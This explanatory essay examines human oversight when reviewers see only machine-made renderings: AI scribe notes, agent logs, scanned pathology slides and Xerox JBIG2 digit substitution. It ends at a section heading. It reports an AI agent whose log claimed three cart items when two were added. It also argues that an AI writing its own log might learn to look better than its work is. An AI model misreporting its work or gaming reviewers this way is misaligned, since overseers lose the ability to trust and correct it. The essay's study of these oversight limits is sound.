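# Human oversight of AI when reviewers see only machine-processed evidence

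## Artifacts, renderings and the limits they set on a reviewer

Human oversight of AI means having people check what AI systems do so that errors or misconduct can be caught and corrected. These reviewers seldom see the system's actions directly and usually read a log, summary or list of steps prepared by software. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a study from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser. One participant, whose task was to order a Hawaiian pizza, added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

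In that episode, the cart was the *artifact*, the original thing or event under review. The log was a *rendering*, any machine-processed version of an artifact that a person inspects in its place. The participant was the *reviewer*, the person whose judgment should catch errors or misconduct. These labels depend on the question being asked. A recording of a medical consultation is a rendering of the consultation, and a note that software writes from the recording is a rendering of a rendering, so information can be lost at each step.

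Medical notes give everyday examples of two of the ways a rendering can mislead. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial "AI scribes", programs that draft the doctor's note, and checked the resulting 565 notes against the transcripts. They found an *omission*, where something in the artifact is missing from the rendering, in 15.4% of the notes. They also found *substitution*, where something in the rendering looks genuine but differs from the artifact. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible, yet the note's physical-examination section described the patient's rash.

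The omission figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a fifth of the notes under a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors that their AI checkers upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

*Selection* is a program's choice of which items a reviewer sees. For example, if an email spam filter moves an invoice to another folder, the user may judge every message in the inbox correctly and still miss the invoice.

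### Blackwell's result on garbling

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell worked out in general terms what a reader can lose when evidence is processed. He treated any source of evidence as an "experiment", meaning a table of probabilities that gives how likely each observation is in each possible state of the world. A *garbling* is the result of a further step, possibly random, that turns each observation into something else without using any further information about the state of the world. If the matrix μ holds the probabilities of the original observations and Q holds the probabilities with which the processing turns one observation into another, the garbled experiment is ν = μQ.

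An ideal reasoner who sees only a garbled version of a signal can never decide better than one who sees the original. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains why. Suppose Ann sees the original signal, while Bob sees only the garbled one and has a rule for acting on it. Ann can run the processing step herself, obtain a signal with the same statistical properties as Bob's, and follow his rule. She can therefore do at least as well as Bob, whatever the decision and however serious the possible errors are. Bob cannot imitate Ann in the same way, because he cannot recover the information that the garbling discarded.

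The converse is also true but harder to prove. If one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision, then the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved this only for problems with two possible states. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. The resulting order is only partial (*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It places an artifact above each of its renderings but often cannot rank two renderings against each other. For example, a written summary of a meeting may keep every decision but lose the tone of the objections, while a ten-minute audio clip may keep the tone but leave out some of the decisions, so which is better depends on what the reviewer has to decide.

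A numerical example from QuantEcon, with a story and payoffs added, shows how lost information can go unnoticed. A test on a machine part gives a high, middling or low reading. Faulty parts produce these readings with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and sound parts with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Software displays high readings as "faulty" and low readings as "sound", and assigns middling readings to either label with equal probability. Half of all parts are faulty. An inspector who must call each part faulty or sound is right 75% of the time with either the display or the original readings, because a middling reading is equally likely to come from a faulty or a sound part and the inspector would have to guess anyway.

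Suppose the inspector can now also send doubtful parts to a laboratory. A correct call scores 1, a wrong call scores 0 and a laboratory test, after its cost, scores 0.7. With the original readings, the inspector sends the middling parts away and averages 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81. With the display, every part looks 75% certain, so the inspector can't tell which parts are doubtful. Making the call directly is expected to score 0.75, more than a test would, so the inspector never uses the laboratory and the average stays at 0.75. A developer who had tested the display only on the two-way decision would have found no loss.

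The theorem depends on three conditions that matter in practice. First, the rendering must draw only on the artifact. If a program adds a patient's old records to a new scan, its output is no longer just a garbling of the scan and may well be more informative than the scan alone. Second, the reasoner must know how the processing behaves. An ideal reader of the shopping log would have discounted it according to how often such logs are wrong, but the actual participant took it at face value. Assuming this knowledge makes renderings look more useful than they are in practice. The third condition, that reading takes no time or effort, has the opposite effect.

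### Shared blind spots

Blackwell's result gives the direction of the loss but not its size, which a simple model with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a rendering keeps the sign of a problem with probability 0.6, and a reviewer notices a visible sign with probability 0.9. The reviewer then catches 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of problems.

Adding a second reviewer who works independently from the same rendering raises the chance that at least one of them notices a visible sign to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the share of problems caught to 0.6 × 0.99 = 59.4%. A perfect reviewer would catch 60%. In general, *n* such reviewers catch *v*(1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ) of problems, where *v* is the chance that the sign survives in the rendering and *r* is the chance that one reviewer notices a surviving sign, so adding reviewers never raises the share above *v*. Someone who treated the two reviews as fully independent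 would multiply two miss rates of 46% and expect the pair to catch 78.8%. That estimate is too high because it ignores *shared blind spots*, errors that several reviewers all miss because they rely on the same rendering.

Agreement between reviewers offers little protection here. In the model, the two reviewers reach the same verdict on 89% of the problems, but in nearly half of those cases both have missed the problem. Spending on a better rendering helps more than spending on more reviewers. Raising *v* from 0.6 to 0.7 lets a single reviewer catch 63%, more than any number of reviewers could catch with the old version. Giving the second reviewer a different rendering, one that keeps the sign 60% of the time independently of the first, lets the two catch the full 78.8%.

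*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, using the same two stages. It assumes that an AI system flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect and that a human reviewer then corrects 80% of the real errors among the flags, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. Perfect flagging would raise that to 80%, but it would not help with types of error that the system cannot detect. When the simulation added ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, 27 jurisdictions reached the study's target under perfect flagging, compared with 21 with AI-selected cases alone.

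Breast screening offers evidence from real reviewers. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screening mammograms, each read by two radiologists who didn't know each other's opinion. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers added 82 along with 530 more false alarms. Despite the second reading, another 162 cancers came to light between screening rounds. Not all 162 should be attributed to the limits of the image, since some tumours may have grown after the scan and both readers may have overlooked others that were visible.

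A different kind of image can reveal cancers that a second reading of the same mammogram would miss. The University of Cambridge, which led a British trial of extra scans, explains that dense breast tissue and small cancers both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide a cancer. *Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques*, by Gilbert, Payne and colleagues, reports the trial's interim results for women with dense breasts and negative mammograms. A short MRI scan found cancer in 17.4 of every 1,000 examinations, and mammography with an injected contrast agent found it in 19.2. Ultrasound found it in only 4.2, so a new kind of image does not always bring a large gain. In the Dutch programme, the second reader had added about 0.8 per 1,000. The ratio between the British and Dutch figures means little, because the populations differed and the British trial chose women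 for whom ordinary mammograms work badly. The trial also could not estimate how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

The model's 0.9 is probably too high for many kinds of review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the study of AI scribes, cites an experiment in which physicians checked AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and missed omissions about as often as false statements. Adding reviewers helps much more when each one catches so few errors, at least until they approach the ceiling that the rendering sets.

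### When the rendering is the better choice

Going back to the original is not always better for reviewers, because they may catch fewer problems there. Suppose a rendering completely hides 40% of the problems, and the reviewer from the model notices 90% of the visible signs in it. That reviewer catches 54% of the problems. If the raw artifact is so long that the same reviewer would notice only 30% of the problems in it, replacing the rendering with the original would cut the number caught almost by half.

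This example is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which applies to a reasoner with unlimited attention. A person who skims a thousand-page file is also garbling it, and may discard the important parts more often than a well-made summary would. The comparison is then between garbling by software and garbling by a tired reader, which the theorem does not rank.

The number of reviewers changes the answer too. If their lapses are independent, the model gives these catch rates:

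| Independent reviewers | Same rendering | Raw artifact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 59.9% | 65.7% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 76.0% |

When tired readers of the original miss different things, each can catch what the others miss, so three of them do better than any number of people working from the rendering. Real readers probably overlook the same difficult passages, which would make the right-hand column too optimistic. Few organisations will pay three people to read a very long file.

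A checker catches more errors when it can look up more of the source material. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts of company financial figures, some with planted errors, against the original statements. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment had no human reviewers, and the exact numbers should not carry over to people, but people are also limited in how much they can look up.

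In a 1971 essay on designing organisations for a world rich in information, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He also proposed that a computer or department that processes information for others saves attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks" (reproduced in *Information and Attention*). By this test, a log that repeats every click doesn't save attention, even if every line is accurate.

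In *Attention Management*, the economists Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) later worked out when a well-meaning sender should hold information back. In their model, the sender wants the reader to decide well but does not bear the effort of attending to the information, and the reader may ignore any part of it. Full disclosure is best in every case if and only if there is a single issue to settle, because all the information then bears on that issue and the reader cannot focus on the wrong part. With several issues, removing some material can steer attention towards the parts that matter more.

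The best rendering in such a model need not be a faithful abridgement. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which the answer to each question is true, false or uncertain. When attention takes some effort, but fairly little, the teacher does best to present some of the true or false answers as uncertain. This mild form of substitution raises the student's expected score. The paper also mentions Lester, Persico and Visschers, who give examples in which a judge reduces sentencing errors by keeping some evidence from the jury.

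These results assume that the sender shares the reader's goal. Lipnowski and colleagues note that a sender with other aims may also withhold information to bias the decision. When people judge from renderings, the loss of information is accidental in some cases, but in others the system under review can influence it. A slide scanner drops detail by accident, so its record on last year's slides is a fair guide to how it will do on this year's. But an AI agent writes part of the log that people use to judge it, and an AI that learns from reviewers' approval may learn to produce work that looks better in the rendering than it is. The 0.6 in the model is then no longer constant. If the system's behaviour lowers it to 0.1 for the most serious problems, the same careful reviewer catches 9% of them, while tests on ordinary problems still show 54%.

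## Pathologists diagnosing from scanned slides instead of glass

Pathologists diagnose cancer and many other diseases by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Many laboratories now scan the glass slides so that pathologists can read them on a screen, which lets a specialist in another city report on a case without waiting for the slides to be shipped. The glass slide is the artifact, and the scan, called a *whole-slide image*, is its rendering. Because the slide survives scanning, the same pathologist can read both versions, and researchers can count how often the diagnosis changes. A *discordance* is a difference between the judgment a person makes from an artifact and the one they make from its rendering.

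### How a slide becomes an image

A scanner first photographs the whole slide at low magnification, and software locates the tissue so that the scanner can skip the empty glass. The software can miss very small or very pale pieces of tissue, as Iwuajoku, Ekici and colleagues found in *An equivalency and efficiency study for one year digital pathology* (2025), a study of a university institute in Munich.

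The scanner then focuses at several points on the tissue. A slice is seldom perfectly flat, so a pathologist at a microscope turns the focus knob to compensate. Most scans record only one focal level, so an area that is out of focus stays blurred unless someone rescans the slide.

At high magnification, the scanner captures only a small area at a time, so it takes many pictures and software joins them. *Digital Pathology Implementation in Private Practice* describes how poor joining can misalign neighbouring patches and leave stripes across the image.

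The finished images are very large. Azam, Tsang and colleagues (2024) scanned British slides at 0.25 micrometres per pixel for *Digital pathology for reporting histopathology samples, including cancer screening samples*. At that resolution, a piece of tissue 15 millimetres square produces an image of 60,000 × 60,000 pixels, or 3.6 billion in total, which takes up about 11 gigabytes before compression. Compression usually shrinks the file by discarding fine variation, and some methods can change what the image shows. *A Systematic Analysis of Discordant Diagnoses in Digital Pathology* (Williams, DaCosta and colleagues, 2017) reviewed earlier comparisons of glass and screen. Most of the papers that discussed abnormal cells reported blurred nuclei and attributed the blur to poor focus, made worse by compression and a limited range of brightness.

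The last step is displaying the image. The monitors in the British study had 1,920 × 1,200 pixels, so at full magnification they could show less than a thousandth of such an image at once. A microscope also shows only a small field at high power, but one pathologist in Munich found it faster for searching a lymph node for cancer, because the viewing software redrew the picture too slowly. A reader can therefore miss something that the scan preserved.

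Blur and stripes are easy to notice, and a pathologist who sees them can ask for a new scan, but a fragment of tissue that the scanner skipped may look like empty glass. The scanners' own checks catch only some faults. In *Digital Pathology Implementation in Private Practice*, scanners reported an error for 46 of 2,172 images (2.1%), including two where the scanner had missed a minute fragment of tissue. When people checked 2,963 images, they found problems in 545 (18.4%), though some of the blurred areas were small. *Potential quality pitfalls of digitalized whole slide image of breast pathology* describes a laboratory that cut its scanning failures from 20% to 2% in three months by checking slides and images more strictly, but the frequency of missing tissue did not fall significantly.

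### Separating the effect of the scan from ordinary disagreement

Pathologists reading glass slides often disagree with each other and with their own earlier diagnoses. A study that finds 20% disagreement between diagnoses from glass and from scans therefore shows little about the effect of scanning unless it also reports how often a second reading of the same glass slides changes the diagnosis.

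*A Randomized Study Comparing Digital Imaging to Traditional Glass Slide Microscopy* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2017) measured how consistently pathologists diagnosed breast biopsies when they switched between glass slides and scanned ones. 172 American pathologists each read the same 60 cases twice, at least nine months apart, without knowing that the second set repeated the first. Those who used glass both times gave the same category of diagnosis in 79% of cases. Those who switched between glass and screen did so in 77%, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.08). So about a fifth of the diagnoses changed even when pathologists used glass both times, and switching added perhaps two percentage points.

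Agreement was lowest, at 73%, among pathologists who used the screen both times, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). The image files were the same both times, so the extra variation probably came from the readers or their equipment. Each pathologist used their own computer, and about half had no professional experience with scanned slides.

Studies that validate a scanning system usually have the same pathologist read each case both on glass and as a scan. This removes differences of opinion between people, but a pathologist who remembers the first diagnosis and repeats it will make the two forms look more alike than they are. Studies usually address this by leaving a gap between the readings, called a *washout* period, to give the memory time to fade.

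The College of American Pathologists' guideline, *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2022), recommends a gap of at least two weeks between reading a case on glass and reading it on screen. In an experiment by Campbell and colleagues that the guideline cites, three pathologists still recognised 40% of cases after two weeks and 31% after four. But average agreement between glass and screen was almost the same in studies with gaps of two to eight weeks (93.2%) as in studies with longer gaps (93.3%). This suggests that memory has little effect on the results, though the studies also differed in their cases and readers.

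Comparing two readings can show that the diagnoses differ but not which one is right, so many studies add a reference diagnosis. This may be the original report, an expert panel's diagnosis or a consensus the readers reach afterwards. The choice of reference can bias the results. If it comes from glass, for example, a reader on glass may have a small advantage in matching it.

Researchers need a rule for deciding whether diagnosis on screen is accurate enough. An ordinary significance test is a poor choice because a small study may find no significant difference even when the screen is worse. In a *noninferiority* trial, researchers instead set a margin in advance, which is the largest increase in error rate they will accept. If *d* is the error rate on screen minus the error rate on glass, they accept the screen only if the upper end of the confidence interval for *d* is below the margin.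 A small study has a wide interval and will usually fail this test.

### The two large trials

*Whole Slide Imaging Versus Microscopy for Primary Diagnosis in Surgical Pathology* (Mukhopadhyay, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) compared diagnoses from glass slides and scanned slides at four American institutions. Philips, which made the scanner, paid for the study and employed three of the authors. Sixteen pathologists took part, four at each site. Four of them read each of the 1,992 cases both on glass and on screen, with about four weeks or more between readings. Other pathologists, who did not know whether a reader had used glass or a screen, then compared each diagnosis with the reference, which was the original diagnosis the patient's own pathologist had made from glass. They counted a *major discordance* when the difference would have changed the patient's treatment or other management.

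The major discordance rate was 4.9% on screen (393 of 7,964 readings) and 4.6% on glass (364 of 7,961), a difference of 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 1.01). The screen easily met the noninferiority margin of 4 points, but that margin was generous and would have tolerated an error rate almost twice as high as the one on glass. The confidence interval is more informative than the pass, because it shows that reading on screen probably adds no more than about one major discordance per 100 readings.

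A small average difference can hide many changes in both directions. In 157 pairs of readings, the pathologist disagreed with the reference on screen but not on glass, and in 127 pairs the reverse happened. About 3.6% of pairs therefore changed in a way that mattered for the patient, yet there were only 30 more disagreements on screen than on glass. Many of these changes probably reflect the ordinary inconsistency that Elmore and colleagues found on glass alone, but how many is unknown because no group in the trial read glass twice.

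Because four pathologists read each case, the results can also reveal errors they shared. If a scan had completely hidden an important feature, all four should have been wrong on screen and right on glass. That did not happen in any of the 1,992 cases. In three cases, all from gynaecology, three of the four were wrong only on screen. These results are good evidence that a properly made scan seldom completely hides a feature needed for the diagnosis, and that most errors on screen come from how people read the image.

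The trial is weaker evidence about badly made scans. About 6% of slides needed a second scan, and staff could try up to five times before the readers saw an image. The trial also dropped two of its 2,000 enrolled cases because the scanner had found no tissue on one of the slides, so the comparison could not count these clear examples of omission. Searching was also easier than usual. Staff had chosen the slides that held the diagnosis, so cases averaged 1.7 slides, compared with seven in the Munich hospital's own validation study. The trial left out blood and bone-marrow diseases, for which pathologists often use higher magnification.

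The publicly funded British study by Azam and colleagues looked at 2,024 breast, bowel, skin and kidney cases. About a fifth of the breast, bowel and skin cases were difficult or moderately difficult to diagnose, and the study treated all 200 kidney biopsies as difficult. Four of the 16 participating specialists read each case both on glass and as scanned slides, at least six weeks apart. Laboratory staff had 766 of the 7,750 slides rescanned, mostly because of blur or missing fragments of fatty tissue.

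The study's headline result is 99.95% agreement between glass and screen on everything that would affect the patient's care. This figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases and between pathologists. The paper's raw counts add up to 7,770 agreeing pairs out of 8,096, or 96.0%. Both figures can be correct, because the modelled one probably describes a typical case read by a typical pathologist, and a typical case is easy. The 96.0% is the better measure of how often a diagnosis changed in this set of cases.

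Azam and colleagues compare their result with 98.3%, the average from earlier studies. Their modelled figure is above that average and their raw figure is below it. A set with so many hard cases should produce a lower raw figure, so neither comparison provides much evidence about the scanner.

A better test is how often each form matched the final consensus. By the raw counts, readings on glass matched it 95.3% of the time and readings on screen 95.2%, a difference of 13 readings out of more than 8,000. The design could have favored the screen, because readers settled important disagreements by looking at the scan again, with the glass available on request. But they also had all the reports made from glass, so a feature visible only on glass would probably have come up in the discussion.

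The study also added evidence on cases detected through cancer screening, for which a 2021 review, summarised in *Digital Pathology Consultation coversheet August 2023* (2023), had found limited evidence on the accuracy of scanned slides. Azam and colleagues estimated agreement between glass and screen diagnoses at 99.93% for bowel screening but 96.27% for breast screening. In the breast cases, diagnoses made on screen matched the consensus slightly more often than those made from glass (98.2% against 97.6%), which suggests that the biopsies were hard to classify in either form.

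The American guideline advises each laboratory to test its own system on at least 60 cases for each main use. If agreement between a pathologist's readings on glass and on screen is below 95%, the laboratory should look for the cause and try to fix it, but it has not automatically failed. Evans and colleagues chose 95% because the average agreement across 33 published studies was 95.2%.

Sixty cases are enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If scanning caused a serious error in one case in 100, the chance of seeing none in 60 cases would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The guideline partly makes up for this by asking laboratories to confirm that each image contains all the material on its slide, and suggests that a technologist could compare the two directly. Pathologists at a teaching hospital in Oxford also complete a second stage of validation, reporting new cases before they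 receive full approval to work from the screen (Kelleher, Colling and colleagues (2023), *Department Wide Validation in Digital Pathology*).

### Where the disagreements concentrate

The average results are a poor guide to any particular diagnosis. In the American trial, appendix and gallbladder readings had no major discordances on glass or on screen, while prostate readings had rates of 11.3% on glass and 12% on screen. The gap between glass and screen was largest for endocrine cases, at 1.8 percentage points. Nine endocrine readings were wrong only on screen, seven of them in thyroid cases. In six of those seven, the pathologist missed or understated a papillary carcinoma, a cancer recognised partly by the appearance of its cell nuclei. Two of the four readers made all seven errors, so the images probably contained the detail needed for the diagnosis.

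Williams and colleagues looked at disagreements between diagnoses made from glass and on screen across 23 studies published from 2006 to 2015. They found 335 disagreements in 8,069 comparisons, about 4%. The glass diagnosis was preferred in 286 of these and the screen diagnosis in 44, with no agreed answer in the other five. Only 28 disagreements could have caused moderate or major harm, but the glass diagnosis was right in 26 of them. In one case, a pathologist reading on screen missed a melanoma that had spread to a lymph node, and in another, the screen diagnosis was invasive cancer when the breast tissue was benign.

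This imbalance would be unlikely if glass and scans produced the same errors at random. It may be exaggerated, because the preferred diagnosis came from the original studies, and any study that treated the first glass report as correct would favour glass. The scans were also older, and most of the studies used 20× magnification, whereas the British study used 40×.

Almost a third of the discordances concerned dysplasia, abnormal growth that can develop into cancer. Pathologists reading on screen missed it or graded it too low more often than they exaggerated it. Another 39 discordances involved finding something small, most often a patch of inflammation but sometimes a tiny tumour or a few microorganisms. Pathologists also had trouble with certain white blood cells because their colour and texture looked different on screen.

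The breast study by Elmore and colleagues shows how a modest loss of accuracy can become a larger problem in practice. For the first round of readings, the researchers randomly assigned 208 pathologists to glass or screen and compared their diagnoses with those of an expert panel. In the table, accuracy is how often readers recognised cases that the panel had placed in a category. Confirmation is how often the panel would agree when a reader gave that diagnosis, estimated for American women aged 50 to 59 who have a biopsy after screening. Atypia means abnormal cells that fall short of cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ means cancerous cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

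| Diagnosis | Accuracy, glass | Accuracy, screen | Confirmation, glass | Confirmation, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 82% | 97% | 96% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 38% | 28% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% | 70% | 57% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 93% | 98% | 97% |

For ductal carcinoma in situ, accuracy fell by five points on screen, but the confirmation rate fell by almost 13. Readers on glass diagnosed carcinoma in situ in 2.2% of the benign test cases, and readers on screen did so in 3.7%. Because most biopsies are benign, even that small rise in false alarms has a large effect on the confirmation rate.

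Suppose, as a simplified example, that 100 of 1,000 biopsies are carcinoma in situ and 900 are benign. Pathologists reading glass slides would find 84 of the carcinomas and raise 20 false alarms, so 81% of their positive diagnoses would be right. On screen, they would find 79 and raise 33 false alarms, so 70% would be right. A woman with a false alarm might have unnecessary surgery. These estimates assume one slide per case and no second opinion, so ordinary practice should be more accurate with either glass or scanned slides.

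Defenders of scanned slides reply, with good support, that pathologists disagree on these cases anyway. Even on glass, readers in the breast study matched the panel on only 48% of atypia cases. When they read such cases twice, they agreed with themselves only 56% to 62% of the time, whichever format they used. Azam and colleagues looked for the problems that earlier studies had reported and found little difference between the two formats. Readers missed *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, six times on glass and seven times on screen. They disagreed with the consensus on the grade of dysplasia in bowel samples 21 times on glass and 28 times on screen, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

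The reply explains why error rates are high for these diagnoses, but not why they were higher on screen in a randomised study where both groups read the same kinds of difficult case. The British results suggest that the gap has narrowed. The British readers were specialists using standard workstations and a newer scanner, while many readers in the American study were generalists using whatever monitor they owned. The older figures may still be the better guide for a laboratory with conditions like those in the American study.

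### Asking for the glass slide

A pathologist who is not satisfied with a scan can *defer*, which means putting off the diagnosis and asking for the original slide. Deferral can keep a poor scan from leading to a poor decision, but only if the pathologist notices that something is wrong.

In routine use, deferral to glass can be very rare. In one month, the Munich institute scanned 20,635 slides, and its pathologists asked for the glass originals of 18, or about one in 1,150. If every case had seven slides and each request came from a different case, that would be about 0.6% of cases. Ten of the 18 were out of focus, and three had tissue outside the scanned area. Three needed polarised light, which makes certain materials shine and which an ordinary scan cannot reproduce. One was missing its coverslip, and one had a very small piece of tissue. Pathologists also requested new scans of 29 slides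 because of poor image quality.

None of the 18 requests was about a doubtful grade of dysplasia, although Williams and colleagues had found that dysplasia caused more trouble on screen than anything else. One month at one hospital is limited evidence, and the Munich pathologists may have settled such doubts by asking a colleague or ordering another stain. But the figures are consistent with people asking for the original when an image looks defective and seldom when it looks clear.

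Pathologists often suspect amyloid, an abnormal protein that builds up in tissue, from its texture and then confirm it under polarised light. In two cases that Williams and colleagues describe, the texture was not visible on screen, so the readers had no reason to fetch the glass slide and do the test. For the same reason, the inspector of machine parts in the earlier example never used the laboratory.

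Readers have some sense of when the screen makes their work harder. In the breast study, they called 38.5% of cases challenging on screen and 30.0% on glass, and they wanted a second opinion more often on screen (42.5% against 35.5%). The British pathologists were less confident on screen, but the difference was tiny. They gave their highest confidence rating to 87.5% of diagnoses on screen and 88.3% on glass. Azam and colleagues found that the overall difference in confidence fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.053), while Snead, Azam and colleagues (2025) call it significant in the project's final report, *Variation within and between digital pathology and light microscopy*.

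Deferral rates also vary between pathologists. *Fifth generation telepathology systems* reports on an older method in which pathologists view slides through a remote-controlled microscope. Ten pathologists deferred 10% of their cases on average, but individual rates ranged from 4.8% to 21.3%. A low rate could therefore mean that the images are good or that the readers are too trusting. To tell which, a laboratory would have to check some of the cases that nobody deferred.

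Laboratories can also set rules for when to use the glass slide, instead of leaving the decision to each pathologist. Williams and colleagues mention hospitals that check the glass after a diagnosis of dysplasia in the gullet, and they suggest doing the same for lymph nodes that may contain very small deposits of cancer. The American guideline also lets laboratories send problem types of specimen straight to the microscope. Such rules protect patients even when the scanned image looks clear and a pathologist would see no reason to check the glass.

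### When diagnostic AI reads the same scan

Diagnostic AI programs take a whole-slide image as input and may mark suspicious areas or propose a diagnosis. A pathologist then checks the result, usually on the same image. In that case, both the program and the pathologist will miss anything the scanner skipped, such as a tissue fragment that contained cancer.

How much the program can help depends on why people make mistakes on screen. If a small tumour is visible in the scan but the pathologist never views that part, a program that examines every area could well find it. In the American trial, other readers usually got the right answer from the same scan, which suggests that many errors are of this sort. If blur has removed the detail that separates one grade of dysplasia from another, a program has no better access to that detail than a person does. It may still give a definite answer, and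 a pathologist who was unsure could take that as confirmation.

Good results for pathologists reading scanned slides do not guarantee good results for AI. The American guideline covers people who interpret images by eye and makes no recommendations about automated analysis. Scanners differ in colour and sharpness. A pathologist can get used to a slightly pinker image, but a program trained on one scanner's images may give different answers on another's.

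Recent studies of pathologists compare scanners with microscopes, so they do not settle whether an AI program treats images from different scanners the same way. Wharton, Ranger-Moore and colleagues (2025), a team largely from Roche, found in *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system* that the company's system was comparable to a microscope for making a diagnosis. Snead and colleagues tested two scanning systems and caution that they did not test others on the market. Two scanners can both work as well as glass for pathologists but produce images that an AI program treats differently. A hospital that changes its scanner would therefore need to test the AI again, even if its pathologists notice no difference.

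AI can also check the quality of the images. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow* tested PathProfiler, a program that flagged 2.7% of the images from biopsies and other small specimens. The same hospital had earlier recorded technical failures in 2.6% of its scans, and the paper presents the similarity as reassuring. But the similarity does not show that the program flagged the right images, because it could reach the same percentage while missing some bad scans and flagging some good ones.

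The paper also cites a laboratory that scanned more than two million slides with a failure rate of 1.19%, mostly because the scanner skipped tissue or failed to find the area to scan. At the Munich institute, which scans 800 to 1,000 slides a day, the same rate would mean about ten failures daily. Staff there check roughly one scan in ten, so they would see about one of those failures, and the rest would be missed unless the scanner or a pathologist detected them. Evans and colleagues expect that AI may one day detect missing tissue before a case reaches the pathologist. It would need a separate picture of the whole slide to do this reliably, because the scan alone may contain no sign that anything is missing.

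## Scanners and image codecs that change what a document says

An out-of-focus area on a scanned tissue slide looks blurred, so a pathologist can notice it and ask for the original glass slide. But office scanners and image *codecs*, programs that compress pictures and rebuild them for viewing, can introduce errors that look sharp. In the best-documented example, from July 2013, a company scanned a building plan on a Xerox copier and the copy showed different room sizes.

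### The building plan

The fault was discovered when a copied floor plan showed a smaller area for a large room than for the smaller room beside it, according to the German computer scientist David Kriesel in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. The plan gave each room's area in a small box. Cluley, in *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents*, reports that two of the areas, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, had both become 14.13.

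Xerox later confirmed that compression had caused the wrong digits. Text recognition, which turns pictures of letters into editable text, had been an obvious suspect because it often misreads digits, but Kriesel had switched it off and saved the page as a plain image. The wrong digits were properly formed. In a cost table scanned on the same model, a 65 had become an 85, and the false 8 had the dent on its left side that a 6 lacks. Stray pixels could not have produced that shape, so the machine must have replaced a whole patch of the image. Kriesel had conceded that he couldn't see inside the software and that text recognition might still have been running.

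He then printed a page of numbers in small type, scanned it and compared the result with the original. Many sixes had turned into eights, while the sixes around them were still correct.

Scanning a page twice did not always reveal the problem. The Xerox WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors in the plan every time, so a second scan would have matched the first. Another model, the 7556, produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs, so a second scan would have exposed the fault.

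In both documents, people noticed the errors because the numbers broke a pattern. The room sizes did not fit the drawing, and the costs should have been in ascending order. If 17.42 had become 17.12, the plan would still have looked plausible.

### How pattern matching turns a 6 into an 8

The scans used JBIG2, a file format for pages of scanned text. The format defines how a viewer should redraw a page, but leaves manufacturers to decide how to compress it. One common method is *pattern matching and substitution*. As Kriesel explained in *First assumptions on the xerox scan error cause*, it builds a dictionary of image patches and reuses them. In outline, the software takes these steps:

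1. It cuts the page into small patches. With small print, a patch may hold a whole character.
2. It compares each patch with those already in the dictionary.
3. If a stored patch is similar enough, it records only a reference to that patch and a position on the page. Otherwise, it adds the new patch to the dictionary.
4. It discards the original pixels of every patch that it has matched. A viewer later rebuilds the page by drawing the stored patches in the recorded positions.

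This saves a lot of space, because a page with 300 copies of the letter "e" may need to store its shape only once. The difficulty lies in deciding what counts as similar enough. Here are a 6 and an 8 drawn on a simplified grid:

```
  6         8

.###.     .###.
#....     #...#
#....     #...#
####.     .###.
#...#     #...#
#...#     #...#
.###.     .###.
```

The 6 and the 8 differ in three of 35 pixels, or about 9%. Two printed sixes can easily differ by as much after scanning, since dust or a ragged edge may change a few pixels. Software that accepts three differing pixels in order to group such sixes together will also accept an 8 in place of a 6. A limit of two pixels would distinguish the digits, but the software would have to store more shapes, making the file larger. Real scans use more pixels per character but involve the same trade-off.

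A pixel count also weights every pixel equally, whereas a person tells a 6 from an 8 mainly by whether the upper loop is closed. An error that affects few pixels can therefore change the meaning substantially. In the cost table, one such error raised a figure by almost a third.

The wrong digit is also hard to catch because it is copied from elsewhere on the same page, so it has the right typeface and size. Unlike a blurred digit, a sharp 8 gives readers no reason to look for the original.

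### Xerox's explanations

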